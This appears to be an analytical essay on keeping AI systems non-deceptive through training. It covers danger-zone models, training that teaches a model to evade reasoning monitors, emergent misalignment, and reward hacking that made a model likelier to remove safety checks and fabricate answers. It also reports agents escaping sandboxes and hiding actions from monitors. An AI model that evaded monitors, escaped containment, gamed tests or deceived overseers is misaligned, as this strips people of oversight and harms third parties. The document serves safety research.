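If no written rule covers a harm, a system has to predict it. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast how a partly finished run might continue and used the forecast to judge the run's safety. On average across four benchmarks, protection rose by 15.9 percentage points over existing monitors, and agents completed 5.1 percentage points more of their harmless tasks. The second figure suggests that looking ahead need not make a system less useful. But both figures are averages from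 a trained model, so they support the average-case half of the argument and provide no guarantee.

An overseer could also penalise the early steps of a possible disaster. Christiano similarly suggested, in reply to the critic's programming example, penalising the first mistake according to its expected effect on what followed. Dividing the penalty for the 100-step disaster equally among its steps would let training correct the system long before the end, provided that the steps took longer than the latency. But it would also punish innocent behaviour, since a system that happened to complete 60 of the steps for good reasons would receive 60% of the penalty for a disaster that never occurred. The overseer would also need a list of the preconditions, and nobody has one for Christiano's thousand tiny pieces.

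No rule about one system's actions covers a sequence in which different companies' systems each supply a few of the steps.

### Limits on the deployment

The remaining repair changes the setting rather than the safety property. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* expresses the hope that developers can stay competitive while applying advanced machine learning only where there is a clear notion of acceptable behaviour. The safety case built on debate likewise relies on continued training only in settings where people can accept a small number of mistakes.

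Some limits are easy to impose. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes without approval. If separate software enforces the cap, it lowers $\rho$ whatever the agent believes about the invoice, whereas a rule that the agent has to follow itself may fail when the agent is mistaken. A grid operator can use different controllers in different plants, so that one unfamiliar reading is less likely to disconnect all of them, and can keep staff who know how to run the network by hand.

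Limiting the number of decisions is far more burdensome. If each decision can lose at most its own share of the value, $\rho$ is $10^{-8}$. Keeping the tighter bound at 1% then requires a latency of at most 10,000 decisions, so the invented fleet would have to retrain every 12 seconds. If it retrained only once a day, it could make only 10,000 decisions a day and would need about 27 years to finish its 100 million.

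Few firms would accept that voluntarily, given the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Christiano expected countries to face the same pressure, since a state that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He also thought that reducing society's dependence on fragile automated systems might be very expensive.

Limits on each deployment do little to prevent a gradual loss of control, since thousands of firms could stay within their own limits while people's share of decisions across the economy kept shrinking. Limiting total delegation would require governments to agree on how much to delegate and to measure how much influence people still had. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to measure this influence, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

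## Keeping the property true at every step of training

Unlike limits on deployment, retraining changes the system itself rather than the setting it works in. The preservation premise is that no update ever destroys the worst-case property.

### Good models, a buffer and a danger zone

Hubinger later pictured training as a path through the space of all possible models. Each update moves the model to a new point. Developers want a path that never enters the region where the model might be deceiving them, because they cannot trust anything they measure there.

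He advised overseers to check a stricter condition that rules out deception instead of looking for deception directly. He usually had myopia in mind. An accounting agent that cares only about getting today's entries right has no reason to mislead anyone for the sake of next year.

Each model then falls into one of eight combinations, depending on whether it has the property, whether it meets the stricter condition, and whether the overseer thinks it does. Only five are possible under two assumptions, that the stricter condition guarantees the property and that the overseer never approves a model that has the property but fails the stricter condition. Hubinger assumed nothing about the overseer's verdict on a model without the property, since such a model might be trying to fool the overseer.

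| Region | Has the property | Meets the stricter condition | Overseer approves | Accounting agent, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cares only about today's entries, and the overseer can see that |
| Buffer zone | Yes | Yes | No | Cares only about today's entries, but is too opaque for the overseer to tell |
| Buffer zone | Yes | No | No | Plans next year's budget honestly |
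| Danger zone, detectable | No | No | No | Hides transfers clumsily |
| Danger zone, undetectable | No | No | Yes | Hides transfers well |

The buffer zone gives overseers a warning while the system is still honest. If they checked only for deception, the first true alarm would come when the system was already deceptive. However, the buffer also forces developers to reject safe models, and a wider buffer excludes more of the useful systems. For example, an agent that cares only about today cannot draw up a budget.

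### Three conditions on the path

The safe initialisation condition requires training to start outside the danger zone. A network of random numbers almost certainly satisfies it, since a system needs some understanding of its training before it can deceive its trainers. But developers often start safety training from a finished language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If that model already had a hidden goal, it would be trying to pass every later check. Each round of online training raises the same worry, because it starts from the system currently in use.

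The buffer condition is that no single update can take the system from the good region to the danger zone. Without it, the accounting agent could pass its check, and the next update could make it both willing to hide transfers and skilled enough to avoid detection. The overseer would approve every version without seeing a problem.

If overseers can check only every 500 updates, the buffer has to be more than 500 updates wide. A small change in the parameters can also cause a large change in behaviour, which makes any width hard to guarantee. Early experience may be misleading too. While a system is weak, its attempts at deception are clumsy and overseers catch them, so the buffer seems wide. If a more capable system starts to deceive, it may do so well from the first update.

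Some evidence suggests that the margin can be narrow. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Turner and colleagues in which fine-tuned models learned misaligned behaviour within a short window of training steps. The models were learning from harmful examples and were not hiding anything, so the result is evidence about how fast behaviour can change, but not about how fast a system can learn to hide it.

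The oversight gradient condition is that updates inside the buffer zone always move the system away from danger. This condition can fail even if the overseer notices a problem in time. For example, the overseer might see that the accounting agent has started planning for next year and penalise the planning. If planning earns more reward than the penalty takes away, the agent keeps planning, and after enough updates it starts protecting its plans from the auditors. Gradient descent is noisy, so Hubinger thought "always" was probably too strict here and hoped for something close to it.

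### Why training on a detection can teach a system to hide

Hubinger thought it would be a serious mistake for developers to treat the detectable part of the danger zone as extra buffer, penalising deception whenever they found it and then continuing to train. The penalty pushes the system towards whatever raises the overseer's rating, and for a system that deceives clumsily, the easiest way to do that may be to deceive better. The overseer's alarm would then stop, just as it would after a real repair.

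A small invented model shows when each outcome is likely. A system cheats on a share $m$ of its tasks, and a monitor catches a share $d$ of the cheating. Each act of cheating earns extra reward $a$, and getting caught costs $c$. The average effect on reward per task is

$$m\,(a - c\,d)$$

Training can change both $m$ and $d$. The slope in $m$ is $a - cd$, so cheating declines as long as $d$ is above $a/c$. The slope in $d$ is $-cm$, which is negative whenever there is any cheating, so the system always gains by becoming harder to catch. If the two are equally easy to change, cheating disappears only if, at the start,

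$$m < d - \frac{a}{c}$$

With $a = 1$, $c = 2$ and $d = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.4. A system that starts out cheating on 20% of tasks stops, and the monitor could still catch about 85% of any cheating. A system that starts at 90% cuts back to about 81%, but by then the monitor catches only half of its cheating, so cheating becomes worthwhile again. The system ends up cheating on about 95% of tasks, and the monitor catches none of it. If hiding is four times as easy to learn as stopping, the threshold falls to 0.2. Penalties therefore work best on faults that are still rare.

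In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor that read its written reasoning, and the model ended up close to the bad outcome. They used hidden tests to check which programs really worked. The saved version they picked cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating. They deliberately picked a badly behaved version, so the figures indicate how far the problem can go, not how often it occurs.

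Their repair avoids using the monitor's verdict, so there is no particular monitor for the system to evade. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer. For one task $x$, the model writes $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output, and the reward for output $o_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|} \log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)}$$

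where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others, the ratio is about 2.9 and the reward is positive. If it has probability 0.8 whatever the reasoning, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. A second rule limits how far the link between reasoning and output may drift from the original model's, so that the model can't easily invent a private code.

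| Version | Cheats | Really solves the task | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17% with the limit, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

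Reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even when nobody trains the model against that monitor. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning, which saves money. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average grade on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 training steps. Their fix recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings. The decline is modest, but it came from an ordinary commercial goal, and developers would have had little reason to look for it.

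### Checking back with an older model

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes a procedure that discards a faulty version instead of training it to behave. It starts from a number $w$, the smallest number of updates after which a new version could fool an overseer built from an older, trusted one. This is different from the number of updates after which the system could become unacceptable, which might be just one. The procedure is then:

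1. Train for fewer than $w$ updates and save the versions along the way.
2. Have an overseer built from the trusted version examine the newest one.
3. If the newest version is unacceptable, search back through the saved versions for the update that introduced the fault.
4. Return to the version just before that update and retrain from there in a way that avoids the fault.

The search takes few checks because each one can halve the range. With 1,000 saved versions, the overseer first checks number 500. If that one is fine, the fault came later, and the overseer checks number 750. About ten checks are enough, provided that a fault stays once it has appeared. If the newest version passes, it can become the trusted one for the next stretch of training.

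This follows the warning about the danger zone, since developers discard every version that has entered it. But nobody has a way to measure $w$, and it might shrink abruptly as the system becomes more capable, just as the buffer might.

Step 4 is also difficult because the same data and rewards would probably produce the same fault, so developers have to change something. If they add a penalty for what the overseer found, they are training against the overseer again, though at least from a version that is not yet deceptive. If they just retry until a version passes, they select for versions that pass, including bad ones the overseer misses. As with Christiano's adversary, the result depends on how often training goes wrong. If 99 attempts in 100 go wrong and the overseer catches 99% of the bad versions, a version that passes has only about an even chance of being good. Needing many attempts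 is therefore evidence against the version developers finally accept.

### How small risks per update add up

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that one update destroys the property without anyone noticing, and let $U$ be the number of updates. If the chance is the same each time and the updates are independent, the chance of losing the property at some point is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^U$$

With 100,000 updates and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per update, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. To keep that chance to 0.1%, the figure used in the earlier expected-loss calculation, the per-update chance $\varepsilon$ has to be about $10^{-8}$.

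Good checking makes this easier to reach, because $\varepsilon$ is the chance of losing the property multiplied by the chance that the overseer misses the loss. If one update in 10,000 destroys the property, training will destroy it about ten times in 100,000 updates, and the overseer can miss at most one loss in 10,000. To get direct evidence for such a figure, by the rule for clean test records, developers would need to observe about 100 million updates without a loss, or a thousand training runs of this length, with an overseer that never errs.

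Updates are not really independent, and the risk may be concentrated in a few short windows, as in the experiment by Turner and colleagues. This concentration does not lower the total risk, since a sum of small risks is the same however they are spread. But if developers knew when the windows occurred, they could better decide when to check.

The running example gives a rough idea of how much retraining is worth the risk. Without retraining, the system loses at most 0.1 of the total value. With $n$ updates, the tighter regret bound reduces this maximum to $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, taking the unknown constant as 1. The figures below assume that each update has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the property, and that losing it means losing all the value.

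| Updates | Loss from ordinary mistakes | Risk of losing the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1,400 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The best choice is about 1,400 updates. Beyond that, each extra update does more harm than good, and at 100,000 the system is barely better off than if nobody had retrained it. If $\varepsilon$ were $10^{-8}$, the best number would be about 29,000 and the total loss about 0.0009. A release to customers can contain many gradient steps, and each step is a separate chance to lose the property, so a developer who releases 1,400 versions may have made far more than 1,400 updates and belong much further down the table.

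### Forgetting dangers that no longer occur

All of this would matter little if $\varepsilon$ were negligible, but *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gave an early reason to doubt that it is. The paper studied agents that learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it because they are avoiding it, and then repeat it.

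In one test game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it climbs too far. The right policy is simply to climb to a certain height and then turn back. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each move will lead to. It soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it drifted into always climbing, and fell. In another game, where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, it kept failing at a constant rate.

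The agent trains on its recent experience. Once it has stopped falling, the falls drop out of that experience, and nothing in the training score preserves what it learned about avoiding them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because there are no falls left to penalise. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the agent its recorded disasters more often, which did not help either.

They added a second network, a "fear model", trained on a permanent record of dangerous situations to predict whether a disaster is a few moves away. The agent loses reward in proportion to the prediction. On the hill, agents with a fear model stopped falling for good within 14 runs. In Seaquest, an Atari game, they scored higher than agents without one but had disasters about as often. Lipton and colleagues also proved that the penalty lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger.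 For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1, the fear penalty is at most 0.5, and the best policy is in danger 1% of the time, the agent loses at most 0.005 in average reward.

These were small networks in toy games, but the mechanism applies directly to a worst-case property. A system that never deceives its overseers produces no deception for training to penalise, so ordinary training does nothing to preserve its honesty except where honesty also scores well. Developers today can keep mixing safety examples into the training data, but those examples help only with the situations somebody thought to include.

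### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes this finding to Qi and colleagues in 2023 and He and colleagues in 2024. He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the network, or that would change the parameters in a similar way, and found that training on them made a model less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a larger effect in audio models, where the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure comes from harmless recordings that the researchers had filtered for closeness to harmful ones, so ordinary data should have a smaller effect.

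These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model can comply with a harmful request without deceiving its overseers, so the results are only indirect evidence about the narrow property. They do show that training can damage a safeguard even when the data contain nothing objectionable.

Emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in general, is closer to the property. Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this with 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. All the datasets of wrong advice produced broadly misaligned models, while correct advice did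 not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder to remove from training data.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the training contained no examples of malice to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of a malicious character from its original training, and that narrow training strengthened it. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many simpler features, they found a feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned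 versions behave better.

This feature might serve as a buffer-zone detector. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active than before, although the score on the main misalignment test was still 0%. The test showed mild misalignment only when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues warn that their search was easier because they knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. Training a model to keep the feature inactive could also make it less reliable as a detector.

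Repair was also quick. Misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with training on correct health advice. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports one answer whose misalignment score fell only from 95 to 55 after further harmless training. Fast repair supports the correction premise only for losses that somebody notices.

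*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried several schedules for the size of the training steps, to see if any would let a model learn to give risky financial advice while staying well behaved otherwise. None did. In most of the paper's experiments with different models and datasets, broad misalignment grew as the model learned the narrow task better. The paper tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still work.

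Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers from an online chemistry forum. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some. Wang and colleagues had reason to be cautious about similar results. When they trained GPT-4o on human-written data, misaligned answers appeared within 5 to 10 steps, but mostly in models that had also become incoherent. Among coherent models, misalignment was below 1%. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was more fragile. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, and harmless human data raised this to as much as three times that level. The new bad answers were mostly of the same few kinds as the old ones, so in that case training amplified an existing fault. Safe initialisation is therefore more important than it looks for systems that will go through many later rounds of training.

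### Reward hacking that the main test missed

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, but Wang and colleagues also studied a fault that arises in ordinary work. They trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that did not notice when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

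Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a developer relying on that test would have seen no difference. Wang and colleagues then tried more specific tests. In one, the model could remove safety checks on its own operation to run more efficiently. In another, it needed a tool it did not have, and could either report this or confidently make up an answer. The cheating copy did worse on both, and its scores worsened as training went on. It had become more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, both of which the worst-case property forbids.

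This is the strongest evidence against the preservation premise among these studies, because an imperfect grader damaged the model's honesty without anyone intending it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature linked to malicious characters was more active than in a comparison model. Someone who knew to look for this sign inside the network could have found it.

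### Whether training is a safe place to fail

The three conditions on the path and the checkpoint procedure all concern which model training produces, and they assume that nothing terrible happens during training. The bandit models that followed Christiano's 2016 proposal include one with a separate training phase, in which catastrophic choices harm nobody. A footnote in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* likewise distinguishes training from deployment by whether people can recover from unacceptable behaviour.

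Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 weaken that assumption. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published in August, the attack happened during a cyber-security evaluation, so the agents were supposed to be in an isolated test environment. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but in September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the safeguards added after July had proved insufficient.

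Developers also failed to stop the system promptly in the September incident. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This is useful evidence about easy escapes, but it doesn't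 show that no escape exists, and a more capable model might find routes that these agents missed.

On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a wider review in July.

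The public accounts do not establish whether the agents meant to evade their overseers or were pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, but this makes no difference to the assumption about training. Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo an attack on another company. The probability $p$ of a breach therefore has to cover training as well as deployment, including early versions that developers have not yet made safe.

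Better containment can restore the assumption for training that needs no contact with the outside world, but not for online training, where failures reach real users by design. Pausing has a drawback too, since any correction that depended on OpenAI's training had to wait while that training was on hold.

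## Failures of both halves from one cause

Training with a weak grader taught a model to cheat on programming tasks and also made it more willing to deceive people. This one fault damaged both halves of the argument, contrary to the independence premise that no single cause would do so.

### When the halves protect each other

How much a shared cause matters depends on the kind of harm. Some harms occur only if both halves fail. Suppose an accounting agent's safety property has a hole, so that the agent would hide a transfer if the books were badly out of balance an hour before an audit. The hole does no harm unless the agent gets into that position, which rarely happens if ordinary training has made it good at bookkeeping. Conversely, if bad training leads the agent to make errors, the property stops it from concealing them, so the overseers can see the errors and repair the training.

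Training has no backup against slow harm. If the agent's reports are slightly too optimistic for years, it crosses no bright line, and only accurate training can correct them. The earlier bound on expected loss adds the two risks together, so it doesn't assume that either half will make up for the other's failures.

In an invented example, the property fails at some point in a system's life with probability 0.1, and the training fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.005. Now suppose that one cause, with probability $c = 0.03$, breaks both halves, and that the figures of 0.1 and 0.05 already include it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that each half fails for some other reason when the shared cause is absent. Then $a = 0.07/0.97 \approx 0.072$, $b = 0.02/0.97 \approx 0.021$, and

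$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\,ab \approx 0.03 + 0.0014 \approx 0.031$$

which is about six times as often as before. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. If developers removed every other reason for bad training, the figure would only fall to 0.03, whereas halving $c$ would nearly halve it. The risk of slow harm does not change, because it depends on the training alone and stays at 0.05.

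### Causes that could break both halves

The most obvious common cause is using one overseer for both the reward and the check. Suppose the overseer does not understand transfers through foreign subsidiaries and gives full marks to reports that omit them. Training then makes such reports more common, and the overseer finds no deception when it checks them. The two failures occur together far more often than they would by chance, because training reinforces the errors that the overseer misses.

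The scheme in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* runs this risk because it deliberately builds the overseer from the system under training. Hubinger also considers a system that internally models what the overseer accepts. Such a system could use that model to misbehave only where the overseer would see nothing wrong.

A separate overseer may still share the system's blind spots if both descend from the same original model. If that model learned something wrong, the system may act on the error and the overseer may approve the action.

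A mistaken specification can mislead overseers that otherwise have nothing in common. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel transfer, and whichever seemed healthier sent the commands. That computer calculated the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent unit could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. One mistaken rule for judging a fuel computer's health had therefore disabled both the control and the alarm.

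Developers could make the same kind of mistake by defining "overseer" as the company's internal audit team and basing both the scoring rules and the deception test on that definition. An agent that misled outside regulators would neither lose points nor fail the test.

A deceptively aligned system violates the worst-case property, and its deception then leaves the average-case training with nothing to correct. Ziegler warned that the reverse can also happen, with a poor training signal producing a deceptive system. In both cases, the failure of one half causes the other to fail, so multiplying their separate probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

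Commercial haste can weaken both halves without any technical fault. A company in a hurry runs fewer trials of the property, gives its graders less time and puts off checking new versions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because cost or negligence can lead it to skip checks that it could perform. Two methods that would fail independently in a laboratory can therefore fail together in a company that applies neither properly.

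### Seven techniques and seven failure conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine which of seven conditions could cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. They count a technique as prone to a condition if there is a non-negligible chance that it would fail to provide safety when that condition holds.

Some of the techniques, including debate and training on human or AI feedback, have already appeared. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system in the hope that the system will outperform its supervisor. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act on goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and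 developers train a stronger one on the combined results.

| Technique | High cost of safety | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier than doing | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
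| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique is prone to the condition. The iterated amplification row is doubtful because Dung and Mai also write that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to deception or collusion.

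The three techniques closest to what companies do now fail under almost the same conditions. The table is also discouraging for one natural version of the combined argument, which uses human feedback as the ordinary training and representation engineering to establish the property. Only early deception and unsafe generalisation defeat representation engineering, but both also defeat human feedback, and the property has to exclude deception.

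Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the last column. Dung and Mai call for much more research on combining them, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

The analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as highly exploratory. A "yes" in the table doesn't give a probability, so two techniques with the same entry could still fail on different occasions. They chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely than it would be in a complete list. The table is useful for finding combinations worth testing, but it can't supply a value for $c$.

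### Language models that make the same mistakes

If AI systems are to oversee other AI systems, it matters how often different models make the same errors, and researchers can measure this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

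These shared errors distort judgement in both directions. A model judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question that it gets wrong. A system trained on such a judge's verdicts would lose reward for being right where the judge is wrong.

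Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

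Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the models together had knowledge that majority voting did not capture.

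More recent models are no better in this respect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, this means that when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

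Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of this correlation. When a reference answer is wrong, good judges are all marked wrong together, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate judges. The tests also measure honest mistakes on short questions with known answers. They are good evidence that a reward model and a checking model could both overlook the same bad report, but much weaker evidence about whether both would miss deliberate deception.

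### Independent programmers, dependent faults

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to one specification, and the system follows the majority, in the hope that the teams will make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

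Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. That is ten times the number expected if the failures were independent, which is about 126 given the programs' individual failure rates.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so distance and different teachers had not prevented shared faults.

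Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss misconceptions that many people share. Something similar might explain why more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, since training may first remove the errors unique to each model.

Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misrepresenting it. Littlewood and Rushby consider the negative reading unfair. They cite the Airbus flight-control systems, which have flown a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure where Airbus used diverse software.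 They think diversity helps on average, but that engineers can seldom say how much it helps a particular system. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions written by similar models may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

Testing cannot show whether very rare failures are independent. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough cases to check that. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and added that the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to assume it.

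### Pairing a complex safeguard with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid part of the difficulty by pairing two very different safeguards, which they call channels. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of faults.

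Let $p_A$ be the chance that the complex channel fails when it is needed. Let $p_B$ be the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is some situation, however rare, in which it would fail. The protection as a whole fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. As a worst case, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the simple channel and does not vary from one emergency to the next. Once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, a failure of the complex channel therefore says nothing about whether the simple one is imperfect, and the chance that the whole protection fails is at most

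$$p_A \times p_B$$

With two complex channels this reasoning breaks down, because a situation that defeats one is likely to be difficult for the other too.

Assessors never know the two probabilities exactly, and a shared fault could mislead them about both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels and arrive at

$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates for the remaining cases. This has the same form as the calculation for the two halves of the safety argument. With $C$ at one in 100,000, $P_A$ at one in 1,000 and $P_B$ at one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would make the product one in 100 million, but $C$ would hold the total at about one in 100,000.

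The worst-case property looks like a good candidate for the simple channel because it is a claim about every situation, so it is either true or false, and it is kept narrow so that it is easier to establish. A hole in the property corresponds to an imperfection in that channel. Ordinary training is the complex channel, which usually keeps the system away from the hole.

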